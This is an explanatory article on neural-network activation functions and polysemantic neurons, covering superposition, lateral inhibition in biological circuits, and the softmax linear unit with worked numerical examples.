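# Activation functions designed to reduce neuron polysemanticity

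## Why do neurons respond to unrelated things, and how could an activation function change that?

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, most of them made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. People who study trained networks would like every neuron to stand for one recognisable thing, because that would make the networks easier to understand. But many neurons respond to unrelated things, and a single one may respond to both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Most work on the problem tries to separate the meanings after training, while a smaller line of work tries to keep them from mixing by training the network with a different activation function. In the best-known attempt, *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the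 AI company Anthropic replaced the usual function in a language model with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete.

### One vector through an MLP layer

Current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a transformer holds a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and it updates that vector block by block. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which works on each token's vector alone. The MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it into a longer one, applies the activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that projects it back to the original length. With x for the incoming vector, f for the activation function and W₁ and W₂ for the matrices:

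MLP(x) = f(xW₁)W₂

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) uses a model in which x has 768 numbers and the expanded vector has 3,072. Each coordinate of the expanded vector is a neuron. Its value before the activation function is its pre-activation, and its value afterwards is how strongly the neuron "fires".

A miniature version has two numbers coming in and four neurons. Let x = (2, 1), and give the neurons the input weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first pre-activation is 2·1 + 1·0 = 2, and the four together are (2, 1, −1, −3). The oldest of the activation functions in common use, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone:

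ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

So the neurons take the values (2, 1, 0, 0). The second matrix has one row per neuron, and the layer's output is the sum of those rows, each multiplied by its neuron's value. If the first two rows are (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1), the output is 2·(1, 0.5) + 1·(−1, 1) = (1, 2). Neurons three and four contribute nothing on this input, whatever their rows contain. The meaning of a neuron matters because the neuron pushes the output in the same direction every time it fires. If you know what activates it and which direction it pushes, you know what it does.

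GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined it as

GELU(x) = x·Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, offers an intuitive reading. Suppose a neuron transmits its pre-activation only when that value clears a threshold. ReLU fixes the threshold at zero. GELU is the average output when the threshold is itself a random draw from the normal distribution. A slightly negative value therefore sometimes gets through, which gives GELU a small dip below zero. A close approximation is x·σ(1.702x), where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

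SwiGLU has a different shape, because it computes two numbers for every neuron. One is a plain linear value. The other is a gate, which goes through the function Swish(x) = x·σ(x), and the neuron is their product. With W and V for the two expanding matrices and ⊗ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate:

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(xW) ⊗ xV

The table shows the results of applying all three activation functions to the miniature layer. For SwiGLU, the four pre-activations serve as the gates, and a second set of weights produces the linear values.

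| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation (SwiGLU: gate) | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 1.95 | 0.84 | −0.16 | −0.004 |
| Linear value (SwiGLU only) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| SwiGLU | 5.28 | −0.73 | −0.54 | −0.14 |

A SwiGLU neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so how much it fires has to be examined in both directions. The activation is almost never exactly zero, though many values are close. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) zeroed the 70 per cent of SwiGLU neurons with the smallest magnitudes on each input, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by less than 3 per cent in most of the models they tried.

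The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the gated layers from 3,072 neurons to 2,048, which leaves both designs with about 4.7 million weights per layer. At that size, log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for GELU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. He offered no explanation, attributing the gain to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted gated layer, according to Liu and colleagues, who list Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Researchers chose these layers for prediction quality, which SwiGLU improved modestly. As Elhage and colleagues observe in *Softmax Linear Units*, nobody designed these layers to avoid polysemantic neurons, so there was at least a chance that some simple change would reduce polysemanticity.

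### Features, and the neuron for cats and cars

The things that neurons might stand for are called features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a curve here, bending left" or "this text is base64" (an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits). This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three ways of tightening it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered and people have not. The third, which they tentatively prefer, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They admit that this is slightly circular.

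A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. The best-documented cases are the curve detectors of InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For instance, when the researchers rotated an image that excited one detector, that detector's response faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

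The same network contains the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, unit 55 in layer mixed4e. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a way to find out what excites a neuron by starting from random noise and changing the image step by step to increase the neuron's activation, with an added term that favours varied results. For this unit, the paper shows the procedure producing cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues list cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars as things the unit responds to.

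Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the neuron detects some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars, because the optimised images contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common ingredient. Elhage and colleagues are more cautious in *Softmax Linear Units*. They cannot rule out some deep similarity between cats and cars, but think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together. That explanation seems right for cats and cars, but the judgement is harder for neurons that respond to less familiar things, and it always depends partly on what a human observer finds unrelated.

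When a network has many such neurons, it becomes hard to analyze, because the natural next step after naming neurons is to study the weights between them. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately. The problem is worse in language models than in image models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several cooperating AI agents to write explanations of neurons, still assumes that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns.

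### Why anyone would expect neurons to match features

For many vectors inside a transformer, there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

Features are usually thought of as directions in the space of possible vectors. When two features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A direction may lie along one coordinate or cut across all of them. If a vector has only linear operations on either side of it, such as matrix multiplications and additions, we can multiply it by an invertible matrix M, then by M⁻¹ just before the next operation. The two cancel, so the network's outputs stay the same for every input, but the vector between them has different coordinates. A feature that was on the first coordinate alone may now be half on the first and half on the second. Because both versions of the network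 behave identically, there is no good answer to what the first coordinate represents. According to Elhage and colleagues, this applies to word embeddings, attention vectors and the residual stream (the running vector that the blocks of a transformer update).

An activation function that works on each coordinate separately breaks the symmetry. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the rotation no longer cancels. With ReLU, the only changes of coordinates that still cancel are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, neither of which mixes neurons together. The architecture therefore singles out one set of coordinates, which researchers call a privileged basis. Many of them use the word "neuron" only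 for the coordinates of such a basis, so in this usage an MLP layer has neurons and the residual stream does not.

A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a feature with its own neuron can have its own threshold, which gives training some reason to align features with neurons. How strong this effect is in practice is an empirical question, and the early evidence from image networks was mixed. *Feature Visualization* reports that Szegedy and co-workers found random directions about as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and co-workers found that neurons were interpretable more often. Its own finding falls between the two, with random directions often looking interpretable but less often than neurons. Ordinary activation functions therefore do seem to encourage alignment,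 but evidently weakly enough that something else can overcome the effect.

### Superposition, the leading suspect

People call a neuron polysemantic when they observe it responding to unrelated features. A proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If this is right, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because a layer with 3,072 neurons can't have a separate neuron for each of 30,000 features. Neurons may also become polysemantic for other reasons, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not establish superposition.

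The proposal is geometrically feasible. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but if the angles may deviate slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. When two features have directions that are not quite perpendicular, the presence of one affects the rest of the network like a faint presence of the other. This error, called interference, grows with the number of overlapping features that are present together.

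Whether the interference from sharing neurons is worth accepting depends on how often features occur. Most features of text are sparse, meaning that they are absent from nearly every input. Very little text is base64, for example, and very little mentions any particular town. Suppose two unrelated features each occur once in a thousand tokens. If each has its own neuron, each neuron is inactive 99.9 per cent of the time. If they share neurons, they interfere at full strength only when they occur together, about once in a million tokens. When only one is present, the combination of active neurons shows which. The false signals that remain are small, and a later nonlinearity can filter out many of them by cutting off low values. In exchange, the network can represent a feature that it would otherwise have to leave out. The tradeoff is much worse for features that are present most of the time.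 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, accordingly names rare features as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

In the image classifier InceptionV1, at least one case of neurons responding to unrelated things looks like more than an accident. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a layer called mixed4c that detects cars by looking for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated the car feature before mixing it in again, so the mixing can't be put down to difficulty telling cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues infer that it frees neurons for other work and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together,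 but their example is only one circuit in one network. Two years later, in *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition was the field's default explanation mainly because it was intuitively compelling, and that there was little evidence for it.

### Making it pay to use one neuron

On this account, the privileged basis favors giving each feature its own neuron during training, while the benefit of packing in more features favors representing each one with a combination of shared neurons. The activation function determines the strength of the first effect. Researchers can therefore try to reduce polysemanticity by choosing a function that favors placing a feature on one neuron over spreading it across many.

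ReLU offers little reward for concentrating a feature on one neuron. A feature that puts 4 on a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), has the same length as one that puts 2 on each of four, (2, 2, 2, 2), and ReLU leaves both unchanged. GELU slightly favours concentration when values are small. It shortens (1, 0, 0, 0) to a length of 0.84 and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to 0.69. A function that squares positive values favours concentration much more. It turns the concentrated vector into (16, 0, 0, 0) and the spread one into (4, 4, 4, 4), whose length is only 8, so the spread feature reaches the next matrix at half the strength. Squaring also makes it harder for features to share a neuron. If two features each add 2 to the same neuron, its value is 16 when both are present, twice the sum of their separate outputs.

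Elhage and colleagues thought several properties of an activation function might reduce polysemanticity. One is superlinearity, where the output grows faster than in proportion to the input. Two others are approximate sparsity, where only a few neurons have sizeable values on any input, and lateral inhibition, where active neurons suppress others in the same layer. ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU cannot produce lateral inhibition within the activation step, because they compute each neuron independently of the others in its layer. The softmax linear unit compares neurons within a layer and has all three properties, at least roughly.

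Elhage and colleagues change the activation function because avoiding superposition during training ought to be easier than undoing it afterwards. But if networks use superposition because it lets them represent more, a function that prevented it should make them worse at predicting text. If a function merely discourages superposition, training can compensate, for example by increasing the weights in the second matrix until a feature that arrives at half strength has its full effect again.

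A standard component of transformers does something similar automatically. Layer normalization, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, takes the values a₁ to aₙ in a layer for a single input, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LN(a)ᵢ = gᵢ·(aᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ

The network learns a gain gᵢ and a bias bᵢ for each coordinate. With gains of 1 and biases of 0, the vector (3, 1, 3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 and becomes (1, −1, 1, −1). The vector (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1), a tenth of the size, becomes the same vector, because layer normalization keeps the pattern and discards the overall scale. So if an activation function penalises a spread-out feature only by shrinking the whole vector, layer normalization immediately afterwards removes the penalty.

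## How do biological neurons suppress one another?

Lateral inhibition is a term from neuroscience, and one of the properties that Elhage and colleagues thought might help in an activation function. Physiologists have measured it in animals since the middle of the twentieth century. Their measurements show fairly exactly how competition affects a group of neurons, but it is harder to establish whether competition also makes each neuron respond to fewer things.

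### The eye of the horseshoe crab

The horseshoe crab *Limulus* has compound eyes made up of small units called ommatidia, each of which sends impulses down its own fibre of the optic nerve. In *Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus*, Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff (1956) lit one unit, recorded from its fibre, and found that the unit fired less when they also lit the units around it. Nearby units suppressed it more than distant ones, and the suppression disappeared when the researchers cut the unit's side connections to the others.

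The inhibition is closer to subtraction than to division. A fixed light on the neighbours lowered a unit's firing rate by about the same amount however strongly the unit itself was excited. *Inhibitory Interaction of Receptor Units in the Eye of Limulus* (Hartline and Ratliff, 1957) reported recordings from two units at once. Above a threshold, each unit lost impulses in proportion to the other's firing rate, and the loss could reach at least 0.2 impulses for every impulse the neighbour fired. *Spatial Summation of Inhibitory Influences in the Eye of Limulus* (Hartline and Ratliff, 1958) showed that the inhibition from widely separated groups of units adds up, and described n interacting units with n simultaneous linear equations.

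Suppose two units would fire 30 and 20 impulses a second if each were lit alone. With a coefficient of 0.2 and the threshold left out for simplicity, their rates when lit together are:

r₁ = 30 − 0.2·r₂

r₂ = 20 − 0.2·r₁

The solution is about 27.1 and 14.6. Both units fire more slowly, but the weaker one slows more, so the stronger one now fires 1.9 times as fast as the weaker, up from 1.5. In the eye, this exaggerates the difference between bright and dim regions. Each unit still responds to light from its own small patch of the scene, whether or not its neighbours are lit.

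### Dividing by the neighbours

The best-known mathematical account of competition in the brain comes from primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many neurons there respond most strongly to stripes at a particular angle in a particular place. The simplest model treats such a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the light falling on its part of the scene, much like a pre-activation in an artificial network. *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (Carandini, Heeger and Movshon, 1997) points out that this model captures some basic facts but cannot explain why neurons become less sensitive at high contrast.

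A maximum firing rate doesn't explain why a neuron's response levels off, because the response also levels off when the stripes are at an angle that barely excites the neuron and it is firing well below its maximum. If an experimenter adds a second set of stripes at right angles to the first, the neuron's response drops, even when the second set produces no response on its own, so something other than the neuron's own input must be suppressing it.

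Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed that the cells inhibit one another in a way that normalises their responses with respect to contrast. This is divisive normalization. Heeger and Matteo Carandini later generalised the rule beyond vision, in the form

Rⱼ = γ·Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

Here Dⱼ is the driving input to neuron j, and Rⱼ is its response. The sum runs over a group of neurons called the normalization pool, which usually includes neuron j itself. The constant γ sets the maximum response, σ prevents division by zero and determines how soon responses level off, and the exponent n amplifies large inputs relative to small ones. Raising the contrast increases both the numerator and the denominator, so the response levels off. Stripes at right angles drive other members of the pool, so they increase only the denominator.

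In a pool of two neurons, one has a driving input of 4 and the other has 2. If σ is 1, γ is 100 impulses per second and the exponent is 2, the denominator is 1 + 16 + 4 = 21. The strong neuron fires at 100·16/21, or about 76 impulses per second, and the weak one at 100·4/21, or about 19. The last column below gives the weak neuron's response to the same input when the strong neuron has no input.

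| Exponent n | Strong neuron | Weak neuron | Weak neuron without its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 19.0 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 5.9 | 94.1 |
| 8 | 99.6 | 0.4 | 99.6 |

At an exponent of 1, the rule is mild gain control. The weak neuron's response falls from 67 to 29 when the strong neuron is also active, but the strong neuron still fires exactly twice as much as the weak one, matching the ratio of their inputs. By an exponent of 8, the rule is close to winner-take-all, where only the neuron with the largest input responds noticeably. The weak neuron is then almost silent when the stronger one is active, even though it fires at nearly its maximum on its own.

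The two neurons have the same denominator, so the ratio between their responses is (4/2)ⁿ whatever else is in the pool. The exponent therefore does all the work of separating strong from weak, while the division keeps the total within bounds. This is easy to miss, because division is the part that looks like competition. A shared divisor with an exponent of 1 shrinks the whole pattern of activity and leaves its shape alone. It can still silence weak neurons if a threshold follows, since a response of 29 may fall below a cutoff that 67 would clear. (The softmax linear unit gets its separation from an exponential instead of a power.)

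Exponents fitted to neurons in primary visual cortex are generally between 1 and 3.5, with an average of about 2, so the typical neuron falls in the second row of the table, where the loser is much weaker but still responds substantially. A population's regime also depends on the stimulus. When several stimuli drive it about equally, normalization is close to averaging, and *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023) describes a near-average as the typical response of a visual neuron to several stimuli at once. When one stimulus is much stronger, the same equation predicts that it will dominate the response. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* (2023) cites recordings from areas of the monkey brain that specialise in categories of object, where winner-take-all described many responses better than averaging did.

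Researchers have since fitted the equation to a fly's sense of smell, to hearing, and to neurons that encode the value of an eye movement. Different circuits can carry out the computation it describes. Ordinary inhibition between neurons seems to account for much of the division in the fly but little of it in mammalian visual cortex. Members of the pool can also have different weights. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021) fitted these weights to recordings from macaques instead of assuming them, and found that a feature was suppressed mostly by features of similar orientation. If that holds generally, neurons with related preferences compete most strongly, whereas the problem with the neuron for cats and cars is that it responds to unrelated features.

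### Sparse codes in theory

Neuroscientists who call a code sparse usually mean both that few neurons respond to any one stimulus and that each neuron responds to few stimuli. If a stimulus activates 5 per cent of neurons on average, then a neuron responds to 5 per cent of stimuli on average, because both figures equal the share of all neuron-stimulus pairs in which the neuron responds.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a demand for sparseness can shape what neurons respond to. They trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. The model minimised

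(reconstruction error) + λ·(cost of the active units)

where λ sets how heavily activity counts against the model. The learned patterns turned out to be small, localised stripes at various angles, much like the preferences of neurons in primary visual cortex. Nobody had put the stripes in. The result makes it plausible that visual cortex uses a sparse code, though a model that ends up with the right preferences may have reached them by a different route from the brain.

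The model leaves open how a circuit would find the few units that should be active. Christopher Rozell and colleagues gave an answer in 2008 with the locally competitive algorithm. Every unit receives a drive b, equal to the match between the input and the unit's pattern. Active units then inhibit the others in proportion to how much their patterns overlap. Once the circuit settles, the internal value u of unit m is

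uₘ = bₘ − Σₙ Gₘₙ·aₙ

where the sum runs over the other units, Gₘₙ is the overlap between patterns m and n, and aₙ is the output of unit n. In one version, the output is the internal value minus a threshold, or zero if the value is below the threshold.

Two units with patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have an overlap of 0.8, and the input (1, 0) gives them drives of 1 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.1 and no inhibition, both units would be active, at 0.9 and 0.7. With inhibition, the first unit's output of 0.9 reduces the second's internal value by 0.8·0.9 = 0.72, to 0.08. This is below the threshold, so the second unit is silent, as it should be, because the first already accounts for the input. The first unit would not inhibit a unit with which it had zero overlap. This makes the competition more selective than a shared denominator, which penalises every unit in the pool for the same total.

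In 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli found a different benefit for division. They applied filters resembling sensory neurons to natural images and sounds. Even when two filters' outputs were uncorrelated, a large output from one (positive or negative) tended to come with a large output from the other. Dividing each output by a weighted combination of its neighbours' activity, with weights fitted to the natural signals, removed much of this dependence. So normalization can make neurons less redundant. But two statistically independent neurons can still each respond to several unrelated things, so independence alone doesn't make neurons interpretable.

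### A fly without its inhibition

The most direct evidence that inhibition keeps a code sparse comes from fruit flies. Projection neurons, many of which respond to most odours, carry odour signals to the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body, the region where flies store odour memories. Only about 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond to any one odour. On each side of the brain, a single large inhibitory neuron, the APL neuron, branches throughout the mushroom body. In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) showed that Kenyon cells excite this neuron and that it inhibits them.

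To find out what the loop does, researchers gave APL neurons a heat-sensitive protein that blocks their output at 32 °C but not at 22 °C, then imaged the Kenyon cells while presenting seven odours. With APL blocked, each odour activated more Kenyon cells, and the response patterns for different odours became more alike. Heat did not have these effects in brains whose APL neurons lacked the protein.

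The researchers also tested whether this affected the flies' behaviour. They paired one odour with electric shocks, then measured how far each fly shifted towards another odour. The similar pair consisted of two chemicals mixed 4:1 and the same two mixed 1:4. In the dissimilar pair, an unrelated odour replaced the second mixture. The genetic method placed the protein in both APL neurons, one or neither by chance, so the team dissected all 694 flies after testing to identify each fly's group. At 32 °C, flies with both neurons blocked did worse than unblocked flies on the similar pair, and the difference depended on temperature, as expected (P = 0.0012 for the interaction). The blocked flies did as well as the others on the dissimilar pair, so they could still learn but had trouble telling similar odours apart.

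Lin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking APL might harm discrimination in some way unrelated to sparseness. Ruling that out would require directly controlling which Kenyon cells fire, which the technology of the time didn't allow. Still, the intervention was about as specific as such experiments get, because it targeted one neuron and didn't impair performance on the easier task.

Reducing APL's production of its inhibitory transmitter, instead of blocking its output, raised Kenyon cell responses only modestly and did not change sparseness. This is probably because weaker inhibition leaves more Kenyon cells active, and they then drive APL harder, which compensates for the reduction. Feedback also explains how the code stays sparse across very different odours. In simulations with only a fixed threshold, Kenyon cells easily end up either silent or firing at almost everything. Adding inhibition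 that grows with total activity lets them respond sparsely to a wide range of inputs.

It is less clear whether the fly's circuit is winner-take-all. *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* (2018), a study of fly larvae, proposes that APL silences weakly active Kenyon cells so that the most prominent input dominates. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021), in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, describe APL's effect in the mushroom body's input region as normalization. *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) reports that APL inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more than distant ones, so the competition is not uniform.

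For polysemanticity, the fly result is encouraging but limited, because inhibition reduces the number of odours a Kenyon cell responds to without selecting for related ones. A cell that responds to 5 per cent of odours still responds to fifty out of a thousand, and nothing in the experiment requires those fifty to have anything in common. Kenyon cells fire when several projection neurons are active together, so the odours a cell responds to depend on which inputs it happens to combine.

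### Neurons for combinations

The cortex has plenty of inhibitory neurons, but inhibition isn't enough to give every neuron in it a single meaning. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and working memory. The monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and had to remember both pictures and their order. Depending on the task, they then either recognised the sequence or reproduced it with eye movements, which made 24 combinations of first picture, second picture and task. Many neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning that they responded to several of these variables at once, often in ways that could not be broken down into a separate response to each.

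Such neurons can be useful. Suppose a later neuron should fire for picture A in the recall task and for picture B in the recognition task, but not for the other two combinations. Let a be 1 for picture A and 0 for B, and let t be 1 for recall and 0 for recognition. No weighted sum of a and t can separate these cases, because the sums for the two cases where the neuron should fire add up to the same total as the sums for the other two. If a mixed neuron m is 1 only for picture A in the recall task, then 1 − a − t + 2m is 1 in the two cases where the later neuron should fire and 0 in the others. Rigotti and colleagues found that the population's activity kept many such combinations separable when the monkeys answered correctly, and fewer when they made mistakes. This correlation fits the idea that mixing helps, but doesn't establish it.

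Mixed selectivity differs slightly from polysemanticity. A neuron that fires only for picture A during recall has a single, compound meaning. A neuron that responds to picture A in any task, and separately to recall with any picture, is more like the neuron that responds to cats and cars. The prefrontal recordings contain both kinds, which is a fair objection to the idea that competition alone produces neurons with one simple meaning.

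Steep competition reduces the number of active neurons, and in the fly this helps keep similar inputs distinct. But these biological examples give little reason to expect each remaining active neuron to stand for something a person would recognise. Mixed neurons may even be useful in an MLP layer, as they are in the prefrontal cortex, because the layer's second matrix takes weighted sums of the neurons, and mixing makes those sums more powerful.

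## How does the softmax linear unit work?

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is GELU with one function swapped for a close relative. GELU(x) is approximately x·σ(1.7x), so a GELU neuron outputs its pre-activation multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, and that number depends only on the neuron itself. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, a function that turns a whole list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. With xᵢ for the pre-activation of neuron i, and a sum that runs over every neuron in the layer, the weights are

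pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

and the new activation function is

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ·pᵢ

SoLU replaces the sigmoid in the approximation GELU(x) ≈ x·σ(1.7x) with a softmax, giving SoLU(x) = x·softmax(x). The sigmoid and softmax are closely related, because a softmax over the numbers z and 0 gives z a weight of eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), which equals σ(z). A GELU neuron therefore behaves roughly as if it were competing with one imaginary neuron whose value is fixed at 0, whereas a SoLU neuron competes with the other neurons in its layer. *Reusing Softmax Hardware Unit for GELU Computation in Transformers* (2024) uses the link between sigmoid and softmax to map GELU onto a softmax operator, so that one circuit can compute both. Dropping the factor of 1.7 doesn't change what the layer can compute, because x·softmax(1.7x) equals SoLU(1.7x)/1.7, and the weight matrices on either side can absorb both constants.

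### Concentrated and spread-out vectors

The table illustrates the effect with four neurons. For each of three sets of pre-activations, it gives SoLU's output vector, its length, and the length of the vector GELU would have produced.

| Pre-activations | Length | SoLU output | Length after SoLU | Length after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | 5.83 | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 2.69 | 5.78 |
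| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | 4.00 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 3.91 |

In the first row, the exponentials are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for each of the two strong neurons and e¹ ≈ 2.7 for each of the two weak ones, and they add up to 114.6. Each strong neuron gets a weight of 54.6/114.6 = 0.476 and each weak one 0.024. Multiplying each input by its weight makes the strong neurons about eighty times as large as the weak ones, up from four times.

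The other two rows matter more for polysemanticity, because they show the same feature at the same strength, first concentrated and then spread out. GELU barely distinguishes between them. SoLU passes the first almost intact and cuts the second to a quarter of its length. (Elhage and colleagues use (1, 1, 1, 1) as their spread-out example, but that vector is only half as long to begin with, which muddies the comparison.)

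### Which of the desired properties does SoLU have?

Elhage and colleagues listed several changes that might reduce polysemanticity, but did not try all of them. The list includes lateral inhibition, approximate sparsity, superlinearity, and giving a model more neurons without making the model larger. Scaling up the whole model might not help, since a more capable model may have more features to represent. SoLU does not add neurons, but other researchers have studied ways to do so. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that wider layers made small synthetic models more monosemantic but required more compute to run. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* reports higher accuracy from widening networks while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant.

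SoLU has the other three properties, each with some qualification.

Calculus shows exactly how strong the lateral inhibition is. Write yᵢ for the output xᵢ·pᵢ. The pre-activation of another neuron j appears in yᵢ only through the denominator of the softmax, and differentiating gives

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = −yᵢ·pⱼ

Raising neuron j's pre-activation shrinks neuron i's output, yᵢ, in proportion to neuron j's softmax weight. In the vector (4, 1, 4, 1), raising the third pre-activation from 4 to 4.1 lowers the first neuron's output from 1.91 to 1.81, close to the predicted drop of 0.1·1.91·0.476 = 0.09. The same increase in a neuron with a pre-activation of 1 would have about a twentieth of the effect. If yᵢ is negative, it rises instead, so the effect is always to push the output towards zero.

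SoLU multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by its softmax value pᵢ to give its output yᵢ. For any other neuron j in the layer, ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = −yᵢpⱼ. Dividing both sides by yᵢ leaves −pⱼ, which does not depend on i, so a small increase in neuron j's input reduces every other neuron's output by the same fraction. A neuron for cats therefore suppresses a neuron for dogs and a neuron for base64 by the same fraction, whereas units in Rozell's locally competitive algorithm inhibit each other according to how much their patterns overlap.

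A neuron's effect on its own output is

∂yᵢ/∂xᵢ = pᵢ + yᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)

This slope is 1.47 for the strong neurons in (4, 1, 4, 1) and 0.05 for the weak ones. Training multiplies the signal that adjusts a neuron's input weights by this slope, so the direct signal is about thirty times stronger for the strong neurons. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) uses a softmax for lateral inhibition in image models, in a separate layer before the nonlinearity. It proves a related result, that the function amplifies the winning neuron's gradients, which leads to larger updates to its weights. The amplification is well behaved only within limits, so the paper recommends stronger weight regularization, inputs restricted to between −6 and 6, or both.

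The sparsity is only approximate. A weak neuron's output shrinks to a small value, such as 0.02, but is exactly zero only if its pre-activation was zero. The next operation can still use these small values, even though they are easy to overlook on a chart of activations.

SoLU is superlinear over part of its range. With three other neurons at zero, raising a neuron's pre-activation from 1 to 2 triples its output, from 0.48 to 1.42. Going from 2 to 4 multiplies the output by 2.7, and from 4 to 8 by only 2.1. Once a neuron has nearly all the softmax weight, that weight can barely increase, so SoLU becomes almost linear.

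### Three thousand neurons

Real layers are much wider, and the width changes the numbers a lot. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) analyses a six-block SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If one neuron in such a layer is at 4 and the rest are at 0, its weight isn't 0.95 but 54.6/3,125.6, or less than 0.02. It needs a pre-activation of about 8 to get half the weight. (In a trained model many of the others would be negative, which lowers the bar.)

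The next table shows a feature of length 12 spread evenly over different numbers of neurons, with the rest of the layer at zero.

| Neurons sharing the feature | Value on each | Length after SoLU | Length after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11.78 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 8.49 | 4.56 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.03 | 12.00 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.07 | 11.98 |

Splitting the feature between just two neurons removes more than half its strength, and splitting it over sixteen removes almost all of it. This loss is much greater than one would expect from the four-neuron example.

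Like squaring, SoLU discourages two features from sharing a neuron. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, describe such a neuron as overreacting when both features are present. In the wide layer, two features that each add 4 to a neuron's input produce an output of 0.07 each when they occur alone and 3.94 when they occur together, 28 times the sum of the separate outputs. A single weight in the next matrix can't correct for this. The effect is much weaker for strong features. If each adds 12, the outputs are 11.78 alone and 24 together, only 2 per cent more than the sum.

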